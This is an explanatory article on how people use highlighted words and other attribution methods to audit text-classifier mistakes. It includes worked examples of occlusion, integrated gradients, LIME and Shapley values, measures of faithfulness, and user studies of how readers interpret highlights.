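# How people use highlighted words and other model explanations to investigate classification errors

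## What an auditor sees and tries to find out

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text a label from a fixed list. Examples include spam filters and systems that sort film reviews into positive and negative or screen comments for abuse. Most classifiers learn from examples. People label a large number of texts, and a training procedure adjusts a model so that its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. Nobody writes down rules, so there is no rule to look up when the model gets a text wrong. A common response is to show someone the text with the most influential words marked in colour, and to ask what they can learn about the mistake from those words. That person is an auditor in the broad sense of anyone who inspects a model's predictions to find errors and their causes.

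### Scores, labels and mistakes

A classifier usually computes a score, which is then converted into a label. Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, scores online comments for toxicity, which roughly means rudeness that drives people out of a discussion. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). It is due to close at the end of 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective returns a score between 0 and 1. The website's operator picks a threshold, perhaps 0.7, and treats every comment that scores at or above it as toxic.

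People tend to take such a score as the model's confidence and can easily read too much into it. Jigsaw scaled Perspective's scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. If a score of 0.8 meant exactly an 80% chance of toxicity in that dataset, then by Bayes' rule the same score would mean a chance of about 26% on a site where 8% of comments are toxic.

A misclassification is a prediction that differs from the correct label. In comment screening, a false positive is a harmless comment that gets flagged, and a false negative is a toxic comment that doesn't. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on comments from news sites, starting from RoBERTa, a language model that is small by current standards. They tested it on 4,000 comments not used in training, and it classified 3,762 of them (94%) correctly. The 238 errors were 118 false positives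 and 120 false negatives. Accuracy was high largely because only 316 of the comments were toxic. The classifier missed 38% of the toxic comments, and 38% of the comments it flagged were harmless.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services for over-moderation, which silences legitimate speech, and under-moderation, which leaves people exposed to abuse. On a test set of mostly veiled hate speech, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful texts and flagged about 1% of the harmless ones. Yet a randomly chosen hateful text scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time, so part of the problem was where the threshold was set, which an auditor could not learn from highlighted words.

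The correct label is also less certain than the term suggests. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) used Wikipedia comments, each rated by at least ten people. A comment's toxicity score was the fraction of its raters who found it toxic. If such scores are turned into labels with a cutoff of one half, as Dhara and Sheth did with theirs, a comment that six of ten raters found toxic gets the same label as a death threat.

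### The audit screen and an invented comment

The usual audit screen shows the text, with some words coloured, and the model's prediction. In the experiment by Carton and colleagues, participants read a comment with the passages that the model had treated as toxic marked in red and the prediction to the right. On many such screens, the colouring, called a highlight, shows token attributions. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attribution method scores each token by how much it contributed to the prediction. The methods differ a good deal in how they calculate these scores.

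Some screens show more than highlighted words. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (2020) describes software that puts a heatmap of the tokens beside a confusion matrix, a table that counts examples by correct and predicted label. An auditor can click on a cell to see, for instance, all the false positives. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a screen for a classifier that separates AI-written from human-written text. A side panel lists the patterns inside the model that contributed most to either verdict, each with an automatically generated description, and shading in the text shows where a pattern is active and how strongly. This shading looks just like a token attribution but measures something different, because a pattern can be very active on a word and still add little to the verdict.

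*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) includes part of a negative film review that a small neural network had labelled positive. The reviewer calls Steve Martin one of the funniest men alive, recalls how hilarious he can be, and then says of the laughs, "you won't find any of them here". The highlighted words include "funniest" and "hilarious", and most readers will immediately feel that they know why the network mislabelled the review.

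A simpler example, invented for the purpose, is easier to take apart. Someone posts a photograph of a puppy with a chewed shoe, and a friend replies:

> Your dog is a stupid adorable menace

A toxicity classifier scores the comment 0.86, above its threshold of 0.5, and labels it toxic. On the screen, "stupid" is dark red, "menace" is pale red and the other words have no colour. The comment is harmless, so this is a false positive. The comment, score and colours are all invented.

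An auditor looking at that screen might have any of three tasks, which discussions of explanation tools often fail to distinguish. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, argue that an explanation is valuable only to the extent that it improves a particular decision. To measure that value, a researcher has to specify what the person can do, which fact the person is unsure of, and how good each action is in each case. The three audit tasks differ in all three respects.

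### Noticing that a prediction is wrong

Here the auditor does not see the correct label. A moderator sees the dog comment, the word "toxic" and the red marking, and has to decide whether to accept the prediction. The moderator is uncertain whether the comment is toxic.

Carton and colleagues consider an explanation useful if it lets people overturn the model's mistakes more often than they discard its correct predictions. Counting only the errors caught would give a perfect score to a moderator who rejected every prediction. Overall accuracy is also inadequate on its own, because someone who approved every prediction in Dhara and Sheth's test set would be right 94% of the time without catching any errors. Carton and colleagues also want the person and the model together to do better than either would alone, since otherwise there is no point in combining them.

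It is not obvious how a highlight helps the moderator answer a question about the comment, because the red marking gives information about the classifier. The moderator can already read the word "stupid" without it. The highlight might help indirectly, by making the moderator suspect that "adorable" had no effect on the classification, but it might equally keep the moderator's attention on the insult.

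Experimenters often measure how well people can guess a model's output, which is a different skill from judging whether that output is right. Nguyen showed people texts with highlighted words and asked them to guess the classifier's answer, whether or not it was correct. Anyone who sees "stupid" in dark red can guess "toxic" without deciding whether the dog comment is toxic. A better general understanding of a model doesn't guarantee better guesses either. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) cites an image study in which explanations improved people's understanding of a model's behaviour but gave them limited help in predicting its output on new images.

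### Explaining an error already known

The auditor now knows that the dog comment is harmless and that the classifier got it wrong, but not why. The word "stupid" may be enough on its own. The classifier may instead be reacting to "your" followed by an insult, a common pattern in personal attacks, or "menace" may have raised the score just enough to cross the threshold.

An auditor succeeds by identifying the actual cause of an error, which a plausible explanation may not do. The auditor can test an explanation by checking whether it predicts how the classifier handles other text. If "stupid" alone caused the classifier to flag a comment, it should pass "Your dog is a silly adorable menace" and flag a complaint about a stupid printer. In Nguyen's film review, the highlights make it plausible that praise for the actor outweighed everything else, but they don't explain why "you won't find any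 of them here" failed to reverse the effect of that praise.

Sometimes a classification error comes from the data or the set of labels rather than the model. In *The record is part of the task* (2026), GE maintenance engineers reviewed all 168 records that a classifier got wrong in a test set of 1,279. They classed each as a model error, a conflict between the written narrative and the recorded label, or a fault that no available label covered. Only the model errors call for a better model. The engineers saw the narrative, label and prediction together, so the prediction may have influenced how they read the narrative, and they did not review any correctly classified records for comparison.

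Once an auditor establishes that "stupid" pushed the dog comment over the threshold, the next question is why the word weighs so much. The answer lies in the training data, perhaps because nearly every comment with "stupid" in it was an attack on somebody, and highlights do not show that data. Hartmann and colleagues describe the same problem on a larger scale in their study of Perspective. Researchers could measure that the service over-flagged African-American English, but from outside they could not establish whether the cause was the choice of annotators, the instructions those annotators received or the texts they read.

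### Finding a fault behind many errors

A systematic fault is a defect in a model or its training data that causes many errors of one kind. In the standard example, Jigsaw's own early tests showed that Perspective scored sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic merely for naming an identity. For the dog comment, the auditor would ask which other comments the classifier gets wrong in the same way. It might flag affectionate teasing in general, or it might flag anything containing "stupid", even a complaint about a printer. These faults affect different people and need different fixes, and the auditor cannot tell from a single comment which one is present.

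Researchers use "bug" and "debugging" in different senses. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) notes that some researchers use "bug" for a single damaging or inexplicable error, but it reserves the word for contamination in the learning or prediction process that makes a model err or learn associations that cause errors. Researchers also disagree on whether debugging ends with finding the cause or must include fixing it.

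*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) sorts earlier experiments into four designs, each with its own measure of success. In the first, people look at predictions and explanations from a model with a known fault, and researchers score whether they identify the model's wrong reasons and whether they would trust it. In the second, people choose between a faulty model and a sound one with similar accuracy. In the third, people suggest changes, and researchers measure how much the model improves. In the fourth, researchers corrupt part of the training data and count how many corrupted examples people find.

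Auditing has two difficulties of its own. First, a fault can also produce correct predictions, which Idahl and colleagues call right for the wrong reasons. A classifier that flags every "stupid" will be right about many real insults, so an auditor who reads only its mistakes will misjudge how far the fault extends. Second, the fault can be hard to find. Idahl and colleagues planted one in a film-review classifier by deleting every negative training example that contained the word "movie", and it affected fewer than 3.3% of the sentences. An auditor who reads 20 of those sentences at random has at best about an even chance of seeing even one affected sentence, and one isn't enough to reveal a pattern. A screen that gathers all the false positives in one place could help this auditor a lot, but it wouldn't help a moderator who has to decide about a single comment.

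### Who does the work, and who stands in for them

According to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, the people who inspect explanations to improve a model are its developers, domain experts and end users. The developers of a classifier for medical records, for example, would need doctors to say whether a highlighted term is a sensible basis for the label. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with engineers of news recommendation systems, cites earlier findings that engineers use explanation tools mainly for debugging and that data scientists often trust them too much.

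For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers between December 2023 and September 2024 about explaining text models. Debugging came up repeatedly, but the most common motive was to justify predictions to users, clients or regulators, and 11 of the 15 found their current methods insufficient for their goals. An explanation can justify a prediction without helping anyone debug it. If it reassures a client that the dog comment was rightly flagged, for example, it has failed an auditor who needed to see that the flag was a mistake.

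Outside auditors have less to work with. Hartmann, Oueslati and their co-authors could only send texts to the five moderation services and read the scores that came back, and computing token attributions for two of the services took two weeks of continuous requests. Regulators tend to want documentation, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes them as asking for explanations that demonstrate compliance. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, and the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The error rate measures how often the moderation makes mistakes but does not identify their causes.

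Few of these people appear in experiments. Carton and colleagues recruited 480 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to judge comments with varying help from a model, and paid them a flat fee plus five cents for each correct answer. They acknowledge that this differs from real moderation, in which trained staff apply written community standards and can usually see a comment's context. Of the 15 debugging studies in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey, seven used participants selected by the researchers, three used crowdworkers, four simulated the human feedback, and one did not report which it used. Crowdworkers are reasonable substitutes when the job is to judge whether a comment is rude, but poor ones for a maintenance engineer or a developer who knows what went into the training data.

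### The hope behind highlights

Carton and colleagues state the hope that if people can see more of how a model reaches its predictions, human auditors will recognise when it is likely to be wrong, because they will see when its reasons are bad. This is an empirical claim, and it can fail in several ways. For example, the highlighted words may not be the ones that drove the prediction, or the auditor may not recognise a bad reason.

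Even with a faithful highlight, an alert auditor may miss an error, because bad reasons and wrong predictions do not always occur together. A classifier could correctly flag another invented comment, "Keep your stupid dog off my lawn or I'll poison it", for the poor reason that it contains "stupid", while giving the threat no weight. In the puppy comment, "stupid" seems a reasonable ground for predicting toxicity, so a moderator who sees it in dark red may take it as support for a prediction that is wrong.

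## How highlights are computed and what they leave out

Attribution methods define a token's "contribution" to the model's output in different ways, so they can give the same token different scores. The differences are easy to see in a classifier small enough to work through by hand.

### The puppy comment in a linear classifier

Suppose a linear model, a much simpler classifier than the one on the earlier screen, classifies the comment "Your dog is a stupid adorable menace". The model has a fixed weight for each word and adds up the weights of the words in the comment. The weight is +2.4 for "stupid", +0.9 for "menace", −1.1 for "adorable" and 0 for every other word. The model also adds a constant of −1.0, called the bias, to every comment's total.

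−1.0 + 2.4 + 0.9 − 1.1 = 1.2

This total, t, is the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that the comment is toxic divided by the chance that it is not. The formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) converts it into a probability, here 0.77. Without "stupid", the total would fall to −1.2 and the probability to 0.23, below the threshold of 0.5. Without "menace", the probability would be 0.57, and without "adorable", it would rise to 0.91.

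A model with a fixed weight for each word doesn't need an attribution method, because the weights already show what each word contributes. A neural network has no fixed weight for a word like "stupid", because the word's effect depends on the words around it. An attribution method has to summarise that behaviour in one number. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that no method can do this without assumptions, for example about what it means for a word to be absent.

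### Five ways to score a word

The most direct method is to delete a word and run the classifier again. Researchers call this occlusion, word omission or leave-one-out. If f(x) is the output for the whole text and f(x₋ᵢ) is the output without word i, the score is

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ)

The score for "stupid" in the puppy comment is 0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54. The score is negative when deleting the word raises the output, as with "adorable". Occlusion takes one extra model run per word and doesn't require access to the model's internals, so outside auditors can use it too.

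Gradient times input does need access to the inside, but it is much faster. A neural network reads each token as a list of numbers, often several hundred, called its embedding. The gradient measures how fast the output would change if one of those numbers changed slightly. The method multiplies each number by its gradient,

aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

and adds up the products for each token. It fails where the output is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit even though it produced the whole output. A classifier that is almost certain a comment is toxic can be in the same position, with gradients near zero for the very insults that made it certain.

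Their alternative, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′ that represents an absence of input. It moves in a straight line from there to the actual text and collects gradients along the way:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the text, and in practice a program samples 20 to 300 points on the line. The scores should add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, so a programmer can check the sum to see whether the program sampled enough points. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues set every embedding in the baseline to zero. They acknowledge that this is not a valid text, but argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

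LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, builds a small linear model that imitates the classifier in the neighbourhood of one text. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. A program makes perhaps 5,000 copies of the text with random words missing and records the classifier's output f(z) for each copy z. It then fits a linear model g by making this sum as small as possible:

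Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The factor π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, so those copies affect the fit most. The weights of g are the attribution scores, and a cap on the number of words keeps the explanation short. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that when a classifier is highly non-linear even close to the text, there may be no faithful linear imitation. They suggest estimating how well g fits and showing the user that estimate.

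Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the popular SHAP method on them. Imagine adding the words of a comment to an empty text in random order and noting how much the output changes when word i arrives. Its Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders:

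φᵢ = Σ (|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum runs over every set S of the other words. Here |S| is the number of words in that set, n is the number in the whole text, and v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those words come before word i. Like integrated gradients, Shapley values add up to the full change in output. Calculating them exactly takes a lot of computation, since a text of seven words has 128 subsets and a text of twenty has more than a million. Programs therefore usually estimate the values from a sample.

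The table shows the puppy comment's scores on the probability scale. The comment scores 0.77 and would score 0.27 without its three weighted words, which leaves a difference of 0.50 to explain. The table omits LIME because its scores also depend on the sample of copies and the choice of π.

| Method | "stupid" | "menace" | "adorable" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.54 | 0.19 | −0.14 | 0.59 |
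| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.16 | −0.20 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.55 | 0.20 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| Shapley values | 0.51 | 0.17 | −0.18 | 0.50 |

On the log-odds scale, all four methods would return the weights 2.4, 0.9 and −1.1. They disagree in the table only because of the curve that converts the total into a probability, but this is enough to change which words are highlighted. A screen that coloured only the two strongest words would mark "stupid" and "menace" under occlusion, and "stupid" and "adorable" under the other three methods.

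### From scores to colours

A model may split "adorable" into two tokens, "ador" and "able". If these score −0.9 and −0.2, the program can add them to get −1.1, average them to get −0.55, or colour the pieces separately. Adding preserves the total, while averaging makes a word look weaker if the model splits it.

The program also has to handle the sign of each word's score. Sundararajan and colleagues coloured words red for a positive score, blue for a negative one and grey for zero. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses a similar scheme for an email filter. Red words push the classification towards spam and blue words towards legitimate mail. A stronger colour means a larger effect, and only the most influential tokens are coloured. An auditor checking a spam newsletter that the filter missed can therefore see which words made it look legitimate.

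Other displays mark only the words that favour the prediction. Such a display of the linear model's scores for the puppy comment would leave "adorable" uncoloured, as the screen did, even though the word lowered the total by 1.1. In Nguyen's misclassified film review, "disappointment" was among the strongest words against the positive label, so a display of only the words favouring that label would omit it. Some programs use the absolute value of the gradient, which makes words for and against the prediction look the same.

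Thresholds remove more information. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) used a cutoff to turn scores between −1 and 1 into marked or unmarked words, to compare them with the words that people had marked as important. For film reviews the best cutoff was 0.05, at which occlusion marked 40% of the words. With that cutoff, a word that scores 0.06 looks the same as one that scores 0.9. Shading avoids this problem. But if the program gives the darkest red to the top score in each text, dark red in one comment can stand for a smaller contribution than pale red in another.

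### Where the methods disagree

Suppose a classifier flags every comment that contains "stupid" or "idiot", and someone writes "What a stupid idiot". Deleting either word doesn't change the output, because the other is enough. Occlusion therefore gives both words a score of 0, and nothing is highlighted even though those two words are the whole reason for the label. Shapley values average each word's effect over the different orders in which the words can be added. If "stupid" is added before "idiot", it changes the output from 0 to 1 and "idiot" adds nothing. In the opposite order, the effects are reversed, so each word scores one half. Sarpong and Commey point out that occlusion checks only one of the combinations that Shapley values average over, the one in which all the other words are present.

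Pham and colleagues tested a classifier, built on the language model BERT, that labelled the sentence "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age" positive. When they deleted each of the seven words in turn, the label stayed positive with a confidence of 1.0 every time, even without "entertaining". Across three tasks, deleting a single word reduced accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points, while LIME's altered copies, which lack about half their words, reduced it by 16 to 26 points.

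The choice of baseline can also change the attributions. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a function that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Integrated gradients attributes half of the output to each input if the baseline is (0, 0), but all of it to the second input if the baseline is (1, 0), because only the second input changes. Both results are correct, as each explains the change from a different baseline.

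A word's score also depends on what replaces it when it is deleted. Leaving a gap can produce odd text, so some researchers use BERT to suggest replacements and average the classifier's output over them. Pham and colleagues showed that this can fail because BERT may put the deleted word back. In a sentence about hot air balloons, BERT fills the gap left by "hot" with the same word more than 99.9% of the time. The text barely changes, so "hot" scores close to zero however much the classifier relies on it. The score stayed close to zero even after the researchers randomised the weights of the classifier's last layer.

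Explanation methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of the differences come from the methods themselves. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested methods on models that should not have associated any word or position with a label, and reports that the methods were biased toward certain words and positions.

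Agreement between explanation methods is only mildly reassuring. In *Ben-Misandry* (2026), a study of Bengali hate speech against men, LIME and SHAP picked out the same top tokens. The paper cautions that this shows consistency with its synthetic data, but does not show that the model understands the category or would work on real text.

### Measuring faithfulness

A highlight is faithful to the degree that it reflects what actually drove the prediction. Nobody has a list of true contributions for a neural network, so researchers test highlights by deleting words. They commonly use two measures in the form that DeYoung and colleagues gave them in 2020, which *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) applies to hate speech. If p is the probability of the predicted label and r is the set of highlighted words, then

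comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without r)

sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(r alone)

A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, meaning that removing the marked words sharply lowers the predicted probability, and low sufficiency, meaning that those words alone give nearly the same probability as the full text. Marking only "stupid" in the puppy comment gives a comprehensiveness of 0.54. The word alone gives a probability of 0.80, so sufficiency is −0.03. Researchers need both measures because a highlight can do well on one and badly on the other. In "What a stupid idiot", marking just one insult gives a perfect sufficiency of 0 but the worst possible comprehensiveness, also 0.

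Researchers also have to choose how many words to delete and how to measure the effect. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which tests LIME and a version of SHAP on language models, uses the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts label changes instead of measuring drops in probability, and *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides the drop by the original probability. Scores from different papers are therefore rarely comparable.

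Deletion tests can still expose a poor highlight. Nguyen removed words from film reviews in order of their scores until a neural network changed its label. Removing words in random order changed the label after 68% of the words were gone, on average. With LIME scores, this fell to 20% when the scores were based on 500 altered copies of the review, and to less than 7% with 5,000 copies, about the same as occlusion. The quality of a LIME highlight can therefore depend heavily on the number of copies, which the reader never sees.

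A more basic problem is that deleting words can produce text unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may drop because the text is strange rather than because the missing words mattered. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) adds softer versions of both measures, which blank out part of each token's embedding in proportion to the token's score.

Deletion tests also favour methods that remove words in the same way as the test does. When Pham and colleagues deleted words from film reviews, plain occlusion beat the method that uses BERT's replacements. When they let BERT replace the words instead, the ranking reversed. They argue that comprehensiveness and sufficiency share this bias in principle. As a check, they removed 10% of the words from the training and test reviews and trained new classifiers. Accuracy fell from 93% to 75% when they removed the words that occlusion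 scored highest, to 76% with the replacement method's top words, and to 89% with random words. Both methods therefore find informative words, but this test concerns new classifiers rather than the one whose mistake an auditor wants to explain.

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) notes that researchers use sufficiency to rank methods, but that a high or low score means little on its own. Its experiments suggest that sufficiency captures the influence of the words outside the highlight.

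### Shapley highlights on misclassified toxic comments

Dhara and Sheth examined their toxicity classifier's errors with Shapley values and integrated gradients. In false positives, Shapley scores sometimes concentrated on a single swear word or political term that was not toxic in context, as in a sarcastic remark about "Lady" Hillary looking down on "us poor, deplorable masses". In false negatives, where the abuse was indirect or rhetorical, the Shapley scores were weak and spread out. Integrated gradients generally spread its scores more widely. For one harmless comment that the classifier got right, the top three tokens were "away", "war" and "to", which few auditors would find helpful.

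This is a plausible account of how a word-driven classifier fails, but the evidence is limited. Dhara and Sheth discuss selected examples, but they don't count how many of the 238 errors fit the pattern or measure faithfulness. They also describe correct detections inconsistently. In the text, a few explicit insults dominate the scores, but in a summary table, the scores are spread over several words. If the text is right, one dark red word doesn't indicate a false positive, because correct detections look the same.

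False negatives are harder than false positives to explain with any kind of highlight. If a classifier doesn't detect sarcasm, the sarcasm has little effect on its output, so there is little to highlight.

### What the colours leave out

An auditor can see from the score of +2.4 how much "stupid" counted, but not why. In one of Nguyen's false positives, the highlighted words included "quentin" and "clint", which the classifier had linked to positive reviews because of the mix of films in its training data. Most participants who saw those highlights guessed the classifier's answer wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues saw a classifier use the word "Posting" to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. The highlight made them suspicious, but the explanation was in the training data, where the word appeared in 22% of the examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

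Colours also don't show how words combine. If either of two words is enough for a label, Shapley values give each word a score of one half. They give the same scores if the label requires both words, as in Sarpong and Commey's multiplication example. The highlights are identical, but deleting one word removes the label only when both are required. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs or the network's logic. Scoring whole sentences keeps the words of a phrase together, but two sentences can interact in the same way.

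Finally, none of the five formulas includes the correct label, so they divide up the model's output in the same way whether it is right or wrong. The puppy comment would get the same scores if a stranger had written it in anger. In *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025), the word "illegal" pushed a classifier towards "biased" both in sentences it flagged correctly (a score of 0.35) and in sentences it flagged by mistake (0.14).

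## What people do with highlighted words

To judge whether a prediction is right, most people scan the highlighted words and ask themselves whether those words are good reasons for the label. They accept the prediction if so, and start to doubt it if the words seem irrelevant. Researchers know this mainly from interviews and from think-aloud studies, in which participants say what they are thinking as they work.

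### Scanning the colours

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports a think-aloud study with 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning. Half judged incomes from tables of personal data. The other half read online biographies and guessed whether each person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, gave its answer below each biography. LIME highlighted words that supported the answer in red and words that counted against it in blue.

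Each participant first judged 16 cases alone and then judged the same 16 with the classifier's help. For eight of these, they saw the LIME scores. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar training cases, with the classifier's prediction and the correct label for each.

The coloured highlights changed how people read. One participant would "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading more. Another complained that the highlights made them "think less", even when the marked words were uninformative. People with a strong opinion tended to discount the classifier's answer. Those who were unsure studied the explanation more closely, and tended to defer to the classifier if they found nothing wrong with the explanation or couldn't make sense of it.

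Participants also paid attention to words that the classifier had missed. One noticed that it had picked up "university" but not "adjunct" in "adjunct clinical lecturer", and took this as a sign that "professor" was the wrong answer. In another case, the same participant saw the prediction "professor" with medical terms highlighted, decided that the person could be a medical professor, and accepted the prediction. Readers can often find a way to reconcile the highlighted words with the label like this, so checking the classifier's reasons is a less demanding test than it sounds.

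### What people said about their right and wrong decisions

Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023), in *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features on How Users Scrutinize Machine-Predicted Categories*, interviewed 30 people who had, or were studying for, graduate degrees. Participants had to decide whether a classifier had assigned medical articles to the right topics, such as surgery or mortality. Each participant read the titles and abstracts of 24 articles, half of which the classifier had assigned to the wrong topic. For 12 of the articles, the screen showed the classifier's confidence, and participants could click to highlight the sentences that most strongly supported the assigned topic. The highlights were produced by running the classifier, a linear model, on each sentence separately.

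Even without help, all 30 participants said they looked for keywords. Sixteen said the highlights affected which sentences they read first, how long they spent on them, or whether they read the rest. Highlights also helped 23 participants double-check decisions they had already made, and 25 used them to scrutinise the classifier's prediction. One participant decided that the classifier was wrong when the most strongly highlighted sentences "do not make sense to me".

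Some of this scrutiny was based on misunderstandings. Twelve participants thought that a sentence's colour showed how many relevant keywords it contained, but a single word with a large weight could be enough to colour a sentence. Ten lost trust in the system after seeing highlights that looked wrong, and one of them stopped using it.

The interviewer then went back over particular decisions, some right and some wrong, without telling participants which were which. Participants said they confidently rejected a topic only when they understood the classifier's mistake. One participant, working without highlights, hesitated over an article labelled as surgery until realising it was about teaching surgeons online during the COVID-19 pandemic. In another case, a highlighted sentence helped the participant see why the classifier had erred, because it contained the right keywords but described future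 research.

People who wrongly accepted a topic often described seeing a high confidence value and relevant keywords in the highlighted sentences. They had not checked whether the keywords concerned the main subject of the article. The classifier had made the same mistake because it counted words without regard to context. Two participants made the opposite error, rejecting correct topics only because the confidence value was close to 60%.

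These accounts are plausible, but people gave them after making their decisions. They also had the confidence values and the highlights at the same time, so the interviews cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

### When the marked words make no sense

The usual strategy fails when readers cannot see why a highlighted word should matter. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) studied this problem in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, using a linear classifier trained on 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fake ones written by crowdworkers. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged reviews that were fake with the share of fakes it caught, was 0.88 out of 1. Yet the words with the most weight were puzzling. "Chicago", "husband", "vacation" and "food" pointed to a fake review, while "street", "bathroom" and "priceline" pointed to a genuine one.

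Eight people familiar with online hotel reviews took part in the lab study. They judged four genuine and four fake reviews, each shown with the classifier's prediction. The researchers warned them that the classifier could be wrong and told them to look at the prediction and the explanation before deciding.

Participants did the same task in both phases of the study but saw different explanations. They saw only the highlighted words in one phase, while in the other, each word came with a written description of a language pattern. For "Chicago", the description was that fake reviews often use generic terms and the names of well-known places or brands. Large language models had suggested these patterns when given the list of predictive words. An interview followed the two phases.

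All eight participants found the bare highlights confusing. One "couldn't imagine why those words were highlighted". The participants still tried to work out the reasons, but their guesses varied. When they could not find a reason, they ignored the highlights or settled on an explanation unrelated to how the classifier worked.

Seven of the eight participants had relied on their own rules of thumb when they had only the highlights. Once they had the written patterns, all eight moved from guessing about single words to thinking about how people write fake reviews. They used the patterns as an additional clue alongside their own rules. Seven agreed with the patterns that matched their own ideas and rejected others. One accepted that fake reviews use extreme superlatives but disagreed with some of the other patterns.

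Qu and colleagues conclude that the patterns supported calibrated trust, meaning that people relied on the classifier more when reliance was warranted. The lab study is weak evidence for this. It reports no accuracy figures for the eight participants, and a single researcher coded the interviews. If everyone saw the highlights without patterns first, as the study description implies, practice may also explain some of the change. A person who accepts only the patterns they already believe in also learns little about whether the classifier is right. However, a larger crowd experiment by the same group found that patterns helped people spot fakes.

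In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people highlighted words and written explanations for predictions about fake product reviews. Participants often found the highlights arbitrary or hard to follow, because they could see which words influenced a prediction but not why. One asked for "a short note next to the highlights". A few liked highlights because they were quick to read.

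Professionals also try to explain why particular words are highlighted. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) used token attributions to look for wording that makes an exam question harder for one group of students than for another of equal ability. The researchers found many of the scores difficult to interpret, and some, on words such as "a", "two" and "for", seemed meaningless. But the phrase "dog walks" favoured students without disabilities, and the researchers suggested that some students with disabilities may have difficulty walking a dog, which may be the reason, though the highlight cannot confirm it.

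### Misreading the colours

People also misjudge how important a coloured word was to the model. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from English reviews, with the words in shades of red. A program had chosen the shades at random, but the workers believed that they showed how much each word had influenced a sentiment classifier. For each sentence, the worker rated one word's importance to the model on a scale from 1 to 7. Since the shades were unrelated to the words, any consistent effect of the words on the ratings had to come from the reader.

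Shade had by far the largest effect on people's ratings, so they mostly responded to the colours. But ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, and then fell. The rise may be due to the larger coloured box around a longer word. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than mildly positive words of the same shade, which suggests that people were partly rating how important the word seemed to them. A word of the same shade also got a lower rating if other words in the sentence were darker. One worker rated a red full stop only 3 because they were unsure why a full stop would matter.

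The F statistic, which measures how clearly a factor affected the ratings, was 729 for the shade, 4.4 for the word's rank among the shades in its sentence, 4.2 for word length and 1.6 for sentiment. All four effects were statistically significant, but these figures cannot be converted into points on the seven-point scale.

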